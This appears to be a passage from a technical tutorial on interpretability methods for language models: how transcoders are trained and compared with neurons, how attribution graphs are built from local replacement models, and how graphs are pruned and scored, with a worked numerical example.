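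When Ameisen and colleagues made the Haiku CLT larger without raising the sparsity penalty, the number of active features went up, so they raised the penalty with size. They chose a target in the low hundreds by eye, because the graphs seemed interpretable at that level. Sparser transcoders don't necessarily reproduce the model less accurately. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used especially sparse transcoders for models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters and standard ones for models with 4 and 8 billion. The sparse ones matched the original model's most likely next token at least as often as the standard ones, and did so 98.7% of the time for the smallest model. This is weak evidence about sparsity because the sparse and standard sets belong to different models. The 98.7% is also hard to compare with the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues reported, because they had removed the easy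 prompts.

Training data matters most for unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues trained the CLT for the 18-layer model on ordinary text, the only kind that model had seen. For Haiku, a chat model, they added fine-tuning data. But when they gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They think the prompt was too unlike the training data. Training on unshuffled tokens also gave significantly worse results.

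Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested whether two training runs on the same data find the same features. They trained pairs of PLTs on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random initialization. They used TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token (here 64) and set the others to zero. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a feature with similar encoder and decoder vectors (a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both).

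With 32,000 features, about 9,800 were shared, and they accounted for 30% of all feature activations. With a million features, only about 22,000 were shared, or 2% of the dictionary and 14% of activations. Two researchers who independently trained the larger transcoder would therefore see mostly different features at this layer. Their graphs might still lead to the same interpretation, because different groups of features can cover the same concept, and people group related features by hand. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared features rather than graphs, so they didn't test this. The result also depends on the type of transcoder. In the TopK runs, many features had barely moved from their random starting point, which would explain why they differed between runs. In a JumpReLU run, most of the features that were ever active had moved a long way.

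A transcoder can also have a skip connection, a trained linear map from the MLP's input to its predicted output, so that the features only have to account for what a linear map cannot. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a skip connection on a replacement model built from neurons. The skip connection reduced the reconstruction error but did not bring the replacement model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's. If the same is true of transcoders, a lower error from a skip connection is not by itself a reason to trust a graph more.

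All these choices can also affect experiments on the original model. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) used six public CLTs on four small models to push a poem towards a different rhyme. The intervention raised the probability of the new word to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. With the latest CLTs for two Qwen3 models, the probability never rose above 0.000005. Jacopin attributes the difference to the transcoders rather than the models, but the experiment cannot fully separate the two because the successful and unsuccessful CLTs belonged to different models.

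In Jacopin's seven main combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, only Qwen3-0.6B appears with two different CLTs. The smaller one raised the probability of the target word by a factor of 33,860 and the larger one by 5.4. Most of that gap came from which feature Jacopin amplified. The smaller CLT reached 33,860 with the feature that best matched the particular word, but only 3.5 with the top feature for the rhyme. A comparison of a PLT and a CLT for Llama had a similar problem. The CLT seemed to have no effect until Jacopin ranked its features by their strongest decoder vector at any layer, instead of only the vector for their own layer. After that it did almost as well as the PLT. Comparisons of transcoders based on steering with a few features should therefore include several ways of choosing them.

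### Using neurons instead

Neurons avoid many of these problems. They need no training, so there is no random seed or sparsity penalty, and they are the units the model actually uses. Arora and colleagues also tested a single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to help the model name a capital. Changing the strength of this neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions like the one about Dallas. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a circuit of 18 neurons in Pythia-1B. Two attribution methods both ranked all 18 among their top 35, so the choice of neurons did not depend much on the method in this case.

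Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders learn many of these neurons anyway. They looked for "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one neuron, in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These features were a minority of each dictionary and were much rarer in early layers, but in the later layers of the Gemma 3 models they accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. In all but one of the transcoders, they made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers.

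Most of the features that the two training runs shared were also neuron features. With a million features per transcoder, the runs shared 22,000, not many more than the 20,480 units in the original layer, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Transcoders may therefore add fewer reliable features than their size suggests.

The same paper tested neurons as a replacement model, keeping only the most active neurons on each token and setting the rest to zero. This worked badly on its own, as Ameisen and colleagues also found. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski added one trained linear map to the output of each layer, the neuron model's next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's than those of a transcoder replacement model. The neuron model's reconstruction error was still much higher. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct makes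 no difference to the model's behaviour. The comparison may favour neurons somewhat, because the linear map was trained partly on next-token probabilities, which the two transcoder losses above do not use.

Transcoders did better than neurons at fine-grained concepts. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated each most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 76% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. They also traced how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". The model used three neurons at layer 22 that each responded to several unrelated things, while the transcoder had features specific to red that combined two to four neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations,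 but noticeably harder at weaker ones.

In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, the public Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. If well-trained transcoders are available for the model, they are probably still a better starting point than neurons, especially for early layers and specific concepts. A researcher who would have to train transcoders should try neurons first.

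Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest starting a transcoder's encoder vectors at the neurons' own directions instead of at random. This made training faster, left fewer features that never activate, and raised the share of features that resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%. It remains unclear whether such a transcoder gives better graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski also recommend at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons. In practice, this rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons and use only some of them on each token. Most leading open models are now of this type.

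## Computing the graph for one prompt

Using transcoders, a researcher rewrites the model's computation on the prompt so that everything between one feature and the next is linear. The researcher can then calculate exactly how much each node adds to each later one.

If transcoders replace the MLPs without correction, errors build up from layer to layer because the features receive inputs unlike those in their training data. The local replacement model corrects the transcoders' predictions at every layer, which Goodfire notes preserves the original MLP outputs.

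### Building the local replacement model

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Save the token embeddings, the attention pattern of every head, the normalization denominators, and the input $x^{\ell}$ and output $y^{\ell}$ of the MLP at every layer and token position.
2. Freeze the attention patterns. Each head still applies its OV matrix to the vectors it receives, but it uses the saved weights to decide how much to take from each position.
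3. Freeze the normalization denominators. A normalization layer often subtracts a vector's mean and then divides by a number that depends on the vector's spread. Subtracting the mean is already linear, so only the division needs freezing. If the denominator was 4 on this prompt, the local replacement model always divides by 4.
4. Compute the features. The encoders turn each saved $x^{\ell}$ into feature activations, and the decoders turn the activations into a predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$.
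5. Add back the error. At every layer and position, subtract the prediction from the real output and add the difference back as a constant:

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}, \qquad \text{MLP}^{\ell}\big(x^{\ell}\big) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell}.$$

If the MLP's real output was $(2.0, -1.0)$ and the features predict $(1.7, -0.8)$, the error is $(0.3, -0.2)$. The error keeps that value whatever else changes in the local replacement model.

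The resulting model matches the original exactly on this prompt. Both models start from the same embeddings, so the attention heads at the first layer receive the same vectors. The saved patterns and denominators are the ones the heads would have computed from those vectors, so their output is also the same. The features then receive the same input as before and make the same prediction, and adding the error gives the real MLP output. The second layer therefore starts from the same vectors as in the original model, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer up to the logits.

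The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's activation function. Ameisen and colleagues describe the local replacement model as a very large, fully connected neural network that spans all the prompt's tokens. Its neurons are the features, and each connects with fixed weights to features in later layers at the same or later positions.

Little of this is specific to language models. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds local replacement models for FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. Building them requires attention patterns that researchers can freeze and MLPs that add their output to a residual stream.

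### The four types of node

- **Embedding nodes** represent the tokens of the prompt, with one node for each position.
- **Feature nodes** represent a feature that is active at a particular position. If the same feature is active on two tokens, the graph has two nodes for it.
- **Error nodes** hold the errors $e^{\ell}$, with one node for each MLP layer at each position.
- **Output nodes** represent candidate next tokens.

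A graph usually includes only the most likely next tokens as output nodes. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for computing these graphs (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), uses the smallest set of tokens that covers at least 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. If a model gives its top four tokens 60%, 20%, 10% and 6%, the graph has four output nodes.

An output node represents a token's logit relative to other logits, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. A feature that raises every logit by 1 has no effect on the output. For a single token, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary, so the edges into "Austin" show what raised its logit relative to the average token. *circuit-tracer* can also trace the difference between two logits. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher could use this to find what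 raised "Austin" above "Sacramento", leaving out anything that raises both equally.

Embedding nodes and error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced backwards from the output ends at a token or an error. The missing part of the MLP output that an error node represents has causes inside the original model, but the local replacement model treats it as a constant, so the graph cannot show them.

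### What an edge measures

An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the amount that $s$ adds directly to the target's preactivation, or to its logit if the target is an output node. For a source feature with activation $a_s$, it is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

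The source is at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$, and the target is at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ between them represents how the decoder vector is transformed on its way to the target.

The sum is needed because a cross-layer feature contributes to several MLP outputs, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that each contribution may influence the target. For a source at layer 3 and a target at layer 6, the sum covers layers 3, 4 and 5. It excludes layer 6 because the target takes its input before that layer's MLP output exists. The edge combines all three contributions into one number, so it doesn't show which layer mattered most. With per-layer transcoders, only the layer 3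 term remains, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler version to study models that take both images and text.

Error nodes and embedding nodes have no activation to multiply by, so the weight of an edge from one of them is its error vector or token embedding multiplied by the same matrix and the target's encoder vector.

### The Jacobian as a sum over paths

A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of one vector changes with each entry of another. Here it relates the residual stream at the source's position to that at the target's. The Jacobian would normally depend on the input, but the frozen attention patterns and normalization denominators make it constant for this prompt.

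The triangle in $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ indicates that the calculation also treats MLP outputs as constants, so the edge includes only direct effects. If the source activates a third feature, which then activates the target, that effect appears as a path of two edges and is not counted in the edge between source and target.

With MLP outputs held constant, a vector can get from one layer to the next in two ways. It can stay at its position in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or an attention head can move it to another position, which multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and the frozen attention weight. A path is a sequence of such steps, and the Jacobian is the sum over all paths $p$ from the source to the target:

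$$J^{\blacktriangledown} = \sum_{p} \prod_{i} \pi_i,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the identity matrix if step $i$ stays in the residual stream, and the attention weight times the OV matrix if it goes through a head. Frozen normalization denominators multiply in as further constants.

Suppose a Dallas feature and a target feature at the end of the sentence are two layers apart. A head in the first layer attends from the last token to "Dallas" with weight 0.5, and a head in the second does so with weight 0.2. Assume that there is no normalization and that both heads copy vectors unchanged. The Dallas feature's decoder vector can move to the last token in the first layer and stay there, or stay at "Dallas" and move in the second. If these are the only two paths, the last token receives $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$ times the vector. A real model has many more paths, including ones that pass through a token in between.

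### Why the edges add up to the preactivation

In the local replacement model, every term in the residual stream comes from a token embedding, an active feature or an error, possibly after some attention heads have moved it. The target's preactivation $h_t$ is the dot product of its encoder vector with the sum of these terms, so each source adds its own separate amount, and that amount is its edge:

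$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}.$$

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already used sparse autoencoders and transcoders to make the computation between features strictly linear.

The formula leaves out constant terms. Most transcoders have an encoder bias and a decoder bias, which are the same on every input, and attention layers can have biases too. Mazur and colleagues combine all of these into a single number $b_t$ for each target, so their edges add up to $h_t - b_t$. Counting the decoder bias as part of the error nodes would also keep the sum exact, but they decided against it because the error nodes would then no longer measure only what the transcoder failed to capture. Error nodes from different programs may not be comparable if the programs treat the decoder bias differently.

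Researchers can also check for bugs by comparing the sum of the edges into a feature with the feature's preactivation from the forward pass. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a post on a personal blog, did this for a toy cross-layer transcoder with 8 layers and 96 features per layer. The largest mismatch was about $10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. Software for large models often discards very small edges and uses lower-precision numbers, so its totals will be slightly off.

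### A worked example

In this example, the prompt has two tokens, X1 and X2, and the model has three active features, A, B and C, one error node, E, and one output node, Y. All activation thresholds are zero, and there are no biases.

| Source | Target | Source activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | A | – | – | 2.0 |
| X2 | B | – | – | 1.0 |
| A | C | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| B | C | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
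| E | C | – | – | 1.0 |
| C | Y | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| A | Y | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| E | Y | – | – | 1.0 |

A receives 2.0 from X1 and nothing else, so its activation is 2. In the same way, the activation of B is 1. The three edges into C add up to

$$h_C = 3.0 - 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0,$$

which is above the threshold, so the activation of C is also 3. The output node receives

$$h_Y = 3.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 5.0.$$

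A is active at the first token and C at the second, so an attention head has to carry the information across. If the head attends to the first token with weight 0.5, and A's decoder vector, multiplied by the head's OV matrix, has a dot product of 3.0 with C's encoder vector, then the weight from A to C is $0.5 \times 3.0 = 1.5$. A's activation is 2, so the edge is $2 \times 1.5 = 3.0$.

The edge from A to Y is only 1.0, but A contributes more than that to the output because it also accounts for most of C's input. B has no edge to Y, but it lowers C by 1.0, which lowers Y by 1.0. Finding a node's total effect requires following every path from it to the output.

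### One backward pass per target

Nobody needs to list the paths to compute an edge. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, adds them up automatically. For each target node, the procedure is:

1. Take the target's input vector. For a feature this is its encoder vector. For an output node it is the vector that produces the token's logit, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary.
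2. Insert this vector as a gradient at the place where the target takes its input, which is the MLP input at its layer for a feature and the final residual stream for an output node.
3. Propagate the gradient backwards to the embeddings, through the residual connections and the frozen attention heads. Block it at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators.
4. For every possible source, take the dot product of the gradient at its location with the vector it adds there. For an embedding or error node, this is the embedding or the error itself. For a feature, it is the decoder vector times the activation, and with a cross-layer transcoder one adds up the results for all the layers it contributes to.
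5. Save the results as the target's incoming edges, and move on to the next target.

In the example, one backward pass from Y gives the edges into Y from A, C and E. The gradient stops at the output of C, so the 3.0 that A contributes through C isn't counted in the edge from A to Y. A second pass, from C, gives the edges into C from A, B and E. Two more passes, from A and B, give their edges from the tokens. The whole graph takes four passes, because E, X1 and X2 have no incoming edges to compute.

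The number of passes is therefore proportional to the number of active features. With 100 active features per token, a ten-token prompt needs about 1,000 passes, plus a few for the output nodes. At the Haiku transcoder's average of 235 active features per token, a 100-token prompt would need about 23,500. Each pass takes roughly as much compute as an ordinary backward pass through the original model, and these passes account for most of the total compute.

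Switching features off one at a time would take a similar number of runs, but each run would show only how much one feature matters for the output. A backward pass shows everything that directly feeds into its target.

Memory can become a problem before computing time does. A program stores the edges in a matrix with a row for each target and a column for each source, so a prompt twice as long needs about four times the memory. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can have millions of edges. For long prompts, programs save time and memory by computing edges only for the most influential nodes.

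Mazur and colleagues had to do this for every graph, because FLUX.1 divides an image into 1,024 positions and the text prompt into another 512. They allowed at most 1,000 backward passes per graph, which took about 40 minutes on one H100.

### Why an exact match is not evidence of the same mechanism

The local replacement model would produce exactly the same logits as the original model even if its transcoders were useless. If no feature were ever active, the transcoders' predictions would not depend on the prompt, and the error nodes would supply the difference between those predictions and the original MLP outputs.

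This can mislead even in a less extreme case. Suppose the transcoder in the worked example had never learned feature C. The MLP still produces the output that C stood for, so this output now counts as error, and a new error node sends 3.0 to Y. The total is still 5.0, with 1.0 from A and 4.0 from errors. B no longer appears in the explanation, because it affected Y only through C.

In that case the large error nodes are at least a warning. There is no such warning if the transcoder reconstructs the MLPs' outputs well but computes them differently. Lange, a co-author of the write-up on cross-layer transcoders that merge steps, compares this in a forum comment to multiplication. Adding up $y$ copies of $x$ gives the same answer as the method taught in school for every input.

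Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges further away. They therefore measure how similar the replacement model's mechanisms are to the original's by making the same change inside both models and comparing the responses. Shabalin and Piotrowski likewise hold that a perturbation should have the same effect on any replacement model as on the original.

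Even when a transcoder has the right mechanism, its edges describe only the feature values on this prompt. Suppose B in the worked example had an activation of 6 instead of 1. Its edge to C would be −6.0, and the inputs to C would add up to $3.0 - 6.0 + 1.0 = -2.0$. That is below the threshold, so C would be inactive and Y would be $0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0$. Someone who kept the original weights and ignored the threshold would subtract 2.0 for C and predict 0.

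*One Nonlinearity Left* measured how quickly such errors build up in its toy transcoder. It reversed the sign of one feature at layer 1 and compared the changes the linear graph predicted in later preactivations with the actual changes. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the changes have the same direction, was 0.997 after one layer, 0.80 after two and 0.48 after six. Keeping the normalization denominators fixed raised the six-layer figure only to 0.52. Most of the error came from features that crossed their thresholds, about 20 of the 96 in each layer.

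The toy has no attention, and the numbers would be different in a language model. But the toy has no separate original model, so none of this error comes from a transcoder that learned the wrong mechanism. When an experiment on a real model disagrees with a graph about effects several layers later, thresholds could therefore be the cause, as could a mistake in the graph.

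## Pruning the graph and scoring its coverage

A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers remove most of it before reading the rest. To choose what to remove, they need each node's total effect on the output, which a single edge doesn't show.

### How much a node influences the output

Ameisen and colleagues compute an influence for every node:

1. Write the edges as a matrix with one row per target and one column per source, and replace every entry with its absolute value.
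2. Divide each row by its sum. An entry now gives the share of the target's input that comes from that source. Call this matrix $S$.
3. Add up the effects along all paths. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $S^2$ contains the total for all paths of two edges, $S^3$ for all paths of three edges, and so on:

$$P = S + S^2 + S^3 + \cdots = (I - S)^{-1} - I .$$

4. Take the rows of $P$ that belong to output nodes and average them, weighted by the probability $p_t$ of each output token $t$. The influence of a source $s$ is $\sum_t p_t P_{t,s}$.

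The original paper calls these matrices $A$ and $B$, but those letters already name features in the worked example.

The right-hand side of the formula for $P$ gives the infinite sum with one matrix inversion. *SCAN* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to edit facts stored in a model, gives a similar formula for matrices with a norm below 1. Attribution graphs don't need that condition because they have no loops. The number of nodes therefore limits the length of any path, and powers of $S$ beyond that limit are zero. In the worked example the longest path has three edges, so $P = S + S^2 + S^3$.

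These are the shares for the worked example, with the inhibiting edge from B to C counted as 1.0:

| Target | Absolute inputs | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| A | X1 2.0 | X1 1.0 |
| B | X2 1.0 | X2 1.0 |
| C | A 3.0, B 1.0, E 1.0 | A 0.6, B 0.2, E 0.2 |
| Y | C 3.0, A 1.0, E 1.0 | C 0.6, A 0.2, E 0.2 |

If Y has a probability of 1, the influence of C is its share of Y's input, 0.60. A has a direct share of 0.2 and contributes $0.6 \times 0.6$ through C, so its influence is 0.56. The influence of E is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.32$, and that of B is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. Each token feeds one feature and supplies all of that feature's input, so X1 has the same influence as A, 0.56, and X2 the same as B, 0.12.

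The powers of $S$ also give a graph's average path length. In the worked example, an influence of 0.20 goes from the tokens to the output along two-edge paths, and 0.48 along three-edge paths, so the weighted average is about 2.7 edges.

Influence is only a proxy for importance, because it ignores signs and activation thresholds. Still, on 20 prompts, it predicted the effect of switching a feature off more accurately than the feature's activation or its direct edges to the output did.

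### Removing nodes, then edges

Pruning starts with the nodes. The algorithm sorts them by influence and keeps the most influential ones up to a chosen fraction of the total influence, by default 80%. In the worked example, the influences add up to 2.28. C, A and X1 account for 75% of that, and adding E would bring the share to 89%. The published pseudocode keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below the threshold, so the default setting keeps C, A and X1 and drops E (the error node), B (the only feature that inhibits anything) and X2 (the token that activated B).

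To prune the edges, the algorithm recomputes the shares and influences on the smaller graph, then scores each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target. Output nodes have no influence in the sense defined above, so the algorithm uses their probabilities instead. In the example, the edge from X1 to A scores 1.0, the edges from A to C and from C to Y score 0.75 each, and the edge from A to Y scores 0.25. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until their scores add up to at least 98% of the total, which here requires all four. With a 90% threshold, it would drop the edge from A to Y.

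With these defaults, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They chose both thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read, and they call the choice arbitrary. The 80% threshold doesn't mean that the remaining nodes explain 80% of the output, because nodes on the same path each get full credit for it. In the example, X1, A and C share a path, so the influences add up to more than 1.

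The pseudocode has two mistakes. It multiplies $P$ by the output probabilities from the wrong side, which gives zero for every node because output nodes have no outgoing edges. The text correctly describes the calculation as a weighted average of the output rows. The pseudocode also ranks output nodes along with all the others, so a literal implementation would delete them because their influence is zero.

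The pseudocode makes no exception for tokens or error nodes, so it can remove either kind. Programs differ in how they treat these nodes. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether code written by a language model is correct, ranks error nodes like any others and includes tokens only if they survive pruning. Mazur and colleagues rank input nodes together with features but never remove error nodes. They also keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches 80%, which in the worked example would include E even if E were an ordinary feature. *circuit-tracer* uses the algorithm from Ameisen and colleagues. The released package defaults to 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, although the example in the paper by Hanna and colleagues sets the edge threshold to 95%. To find out which nodes a program exempts, a user can prune to about 1% and see which nodes remain.

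To limit a long prompt's graph to its most influential nodes, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build it in order of importance. They compute the inputs of the output nodes, estimate the influence of every node found so far, compute the inputs of the most influential ones, and repeat the last two steps until they reach a target number of nodes. They update the estimates along the way because a node's estimated influence can rise as more inputs are computed. In the worked example, a backward pass from Y gives C an influence of 0.60 and A only 0.20, but a second pass, from C, raises A to 0.56. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* updates its estimates in this way while working through its 7,500 features, and Hanna and colleagues use 7,500 as the package's default limit.

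### The replacement and completeness scores

Since every path leads back to a token or an error node, the replacement score is the tokens' part of the total:

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\text{influence of tokens}}{\text{influence of tokens} + \text{influence of error nodes}} .$$

In the worked example, the tokens have an influence of $0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68$ and the error node has 0.32, so the score is 0.68.

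The replacement score compares paths that begin at tokens with paths that begin at errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) instead describes it as the fraction of the influence from tokens that passes only through non-error nodes. That fraction would always be 1, because error nodes have no inputs, so no path from a token can pass through one.

The completeness score looks at each node separately. For every node that has inputs, it takes the share of those inputs that doesn't come from errors, then averages these shares, weighted by influence. Output nodes count with their probability. In the example, 80% of the input to Y and to C comes from features, and A and B have no error in their input:

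$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.60 \times 0.8 + 0.56 \times 1 + 0.12 \times 1}{1 + 0.60 + 0.56 + 0.12} = \frac{1.96}{2.28} \approx 0.86 .$$

The score depends on which nodes are included in the average. A program that also included the tokens and the error node, and treated them as fully explained because they have no error in their input, would report 0.90 for the same graph. So a difference of a few hundredths between scores from two programs may not reflect any difference between the graphs.

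Completeness gives partial credit when a feature near the output receives most of its input from other features, even if those features get their own input from errors. The replacement score gives credit only for paths that go all the way back to the prompt, so errors along the way compound. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track improvements in their transcoders and to flag prompts on which the method works badly, but they don't treat either score as a goal in itself.

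Both scores also apply to other kinds of graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses them on graphs in which each feature describes a whole turn of a conversation.

### Why removed nodes count as errors

If we scored only the pruned graph from the worked example, the replacement and completeness scores would both be 1.0, because E, B and X2 are gone and all of the remaining influence comes from X1. Both scores would be higher than the full graph's, although the pruned graph explains less. Scoring this way would let people raise a graph's scores by deleting the parts they didn't understand.

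Ameisen and colleagues therefore count pruned nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. In the example, the shares stay the same as in the full graph, but B now counts as an error node with an influence of 0.12, and the token behind it gets no credit. The replacement score falls from 0.68 to 0.56. Completeness falls to about 0.80, because only 60% of the input to C now comes from a node still in the graph. Unexplored nodes also count as errors when a program stops before it has explored every node. Mazur and colleagues similarly fold their unexplored features into separate error nodes.

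This rule also shows a weakness in *CodeCircuit*, which treats the total influence of the error nodes left after pruning as a measure of unexplained computation. In the worked example, that total would be zero because pruning removed E. In a real graph, many error nodes may be individually too small to survive pruning, so the total can be much too low.

After pruning, the edges into a node may also no longer add up to its preactivation. In the example, the remaining edges into Y add up to 4.0 instead of 5.0. The one remaining edge into C, 3.0, still equals C's preactivation, but only because the two missing edges, −1.0 and 1.0, cancel. In Mazur and colleagues' image-model graphs, pruning reduced the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about 10, and it raised the average relative error in these sums by about 4 percentage points.

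### Choosing a threshold

Ameisen and colleagues published graphs of one acronym prompt at four node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. By the time the graph is small enough to study closely, the nodes that could be removed with little loss of completeness are gone. These numbers come from one short prompt and will differ for others, but one would expect this pattern because the algorithm removes the least influential nodes first.

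A reasonable approach is to read the graph at 0.8 and go back to 0.9 or 0.95 if a step seems to be missing. An inhibiting feature with a small influence, like B, may appear only at a higher setting.

*CIRCUS* (2026) tries to make the result depend less on any one threshold. It prunes the same graph with many combinations of node and edge thresholds, then scores each edge by the fraction of the resulting graphs that contain it. In the worked example, with the node threshold at 0.8 and edge thresholds of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, the edge from A to Y appears in two of three graphs and scores 0.67, while the other three edges score 1. The score measures only how often an edge is kept across the chosen settings, and *CIRCUS* states that it carries no formal statistical guarantee. When the settings differ mainly in strictness, the edges in the smallest graph will usually be in the others too, so the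 edges with a score of 1 are roughly those kept at the strictest setting. A score of 1 is useful for deciding which edges to read first, but it isn't independent evidence that the original model uses them.

After pruning, a person usually selects an even smaller set of nodes to describe. Ameisen and colleagues don't score these hand-picked graphs because they omit parts that are necessary but dull. Neuronpedia, a website where users can compute and annotate graphs, does score them. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), its versions of both scores give credit only to features that the user has grouped. A low score on Neuronpedia can therefore mean either that the transcoder failed or that the user hasn't grouped the other features. Users can tell which by checking the score for the full graph.

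### What is lost by ignoring signs

Taking absolute values lets the shares add up to 1, but it treats a feature that suppresses the output like one that promotes it. This matters most when large effects cancel. Suppose one feature adds 10 to a logit, another subtracts 9 and a third adds 1. The total is 2, and the third feature accounts for half of it. By absolute value its share is 0.05, so pruning will probably remove it and keep the two features that nearly cancel each other.

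The same problem can affect a single node. If a feature adds 2 to the output through one path and subtracts 2 through another, switching it off doesn't change the output, provided that no later feature crosses its threshold. The first feature's influence still counts both paths in full.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) raises the issue for a different method, which ranks a model's individual weights by absolute attribution and can therefore select connections whose effects oppose each other.

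Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative edges to zero. In the worked example, this would reduce B's influence to zero and lower the replacement score from 0.68 to 0.65. Inhibition would then be ignored, which seems worse for any question about why a model did not say something. Keeping the signs and dividing by the net total doesn't work either. In the example with three features, the shares would be 5, −4.5 and 0.5, and multiplying such numbers along a path would soon give values that are no longer shares of anything.

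Combining nodes before pruning can also cause the opposite problem, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Graphs for image models contain so many positions that Mazur and colleagues add up each feature's effects over all of them, which cuts a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to about 1,000. They note that this can hide cancellations. For example, a feature that adds 3 at one position and subtracts 3 at another would seem to do nothing.

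A researcher can look up the sign of any edge that survives pruning, so the main risk comes from what pruning removed. When a feature has large positive and negative inputs, it helps to check all its inputs, including the pruned ones, before deciding what activated it.

### When error nodes dominate

The clearest published example of a graph that fails because of error nodes is the one for a malware request in scrambled capitals, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. The graph showed the last step, in which features related to refusal were active at the start of the model's reply, but the paths leading back from those features stopped at error nodes on the scrambled words.

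In a made-up graph of this kind, the output gets all of its input from one refusal feature, which gets 90% of its input from errors and 10% from tokens. The replacement score is 0.10. The completeness score is 0.55, the average of 1.0 for the output and 0.10 for the feature. Completeness alone would suggest that the graph explains about half of what happened, but the graph traces only 10% of the refusal back to the prompt. The replacement score is therefore the better first check when the question is what in the prompt caused a response.

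Raising the pruning threshold doesn't help, because the missing steps were never in the graph. Rewriting the request in normal spelling would probably produce a more readable graph, but that graph would explain how the model handles a different prompt. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when a large part of its influence starts at error nodes. Neither they nor Ameisen and colleagues name a score below which a graph is useless. Such a cutoff would be hard to justify, since Ameisen and colleagues found interpretable mechanisms in many graphs that also contained error nodes. A graph's usefulness depends on whether the errors lie on the path in question.

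### Comparing scores between transcoders

The scores also depend on how many features are active. *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four transcoder designs on the same 100 prompts. Its own design, which distributes a limited number of active features across layers, scored highest on both replacement and completeness. With the same budget of 360 active features per token, it beat a version that sets the number separately for each layer by 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness. A JumpReLU transcoder came second on replacement despite having the highest reconstruction error. The paper attributes this to its 452 active features per token, which give the graph more paths through features. A higher replacement score can therefore come from a denser graph, which is harder to read. Comparisons between transcoders are fair only at a similar number of active features.

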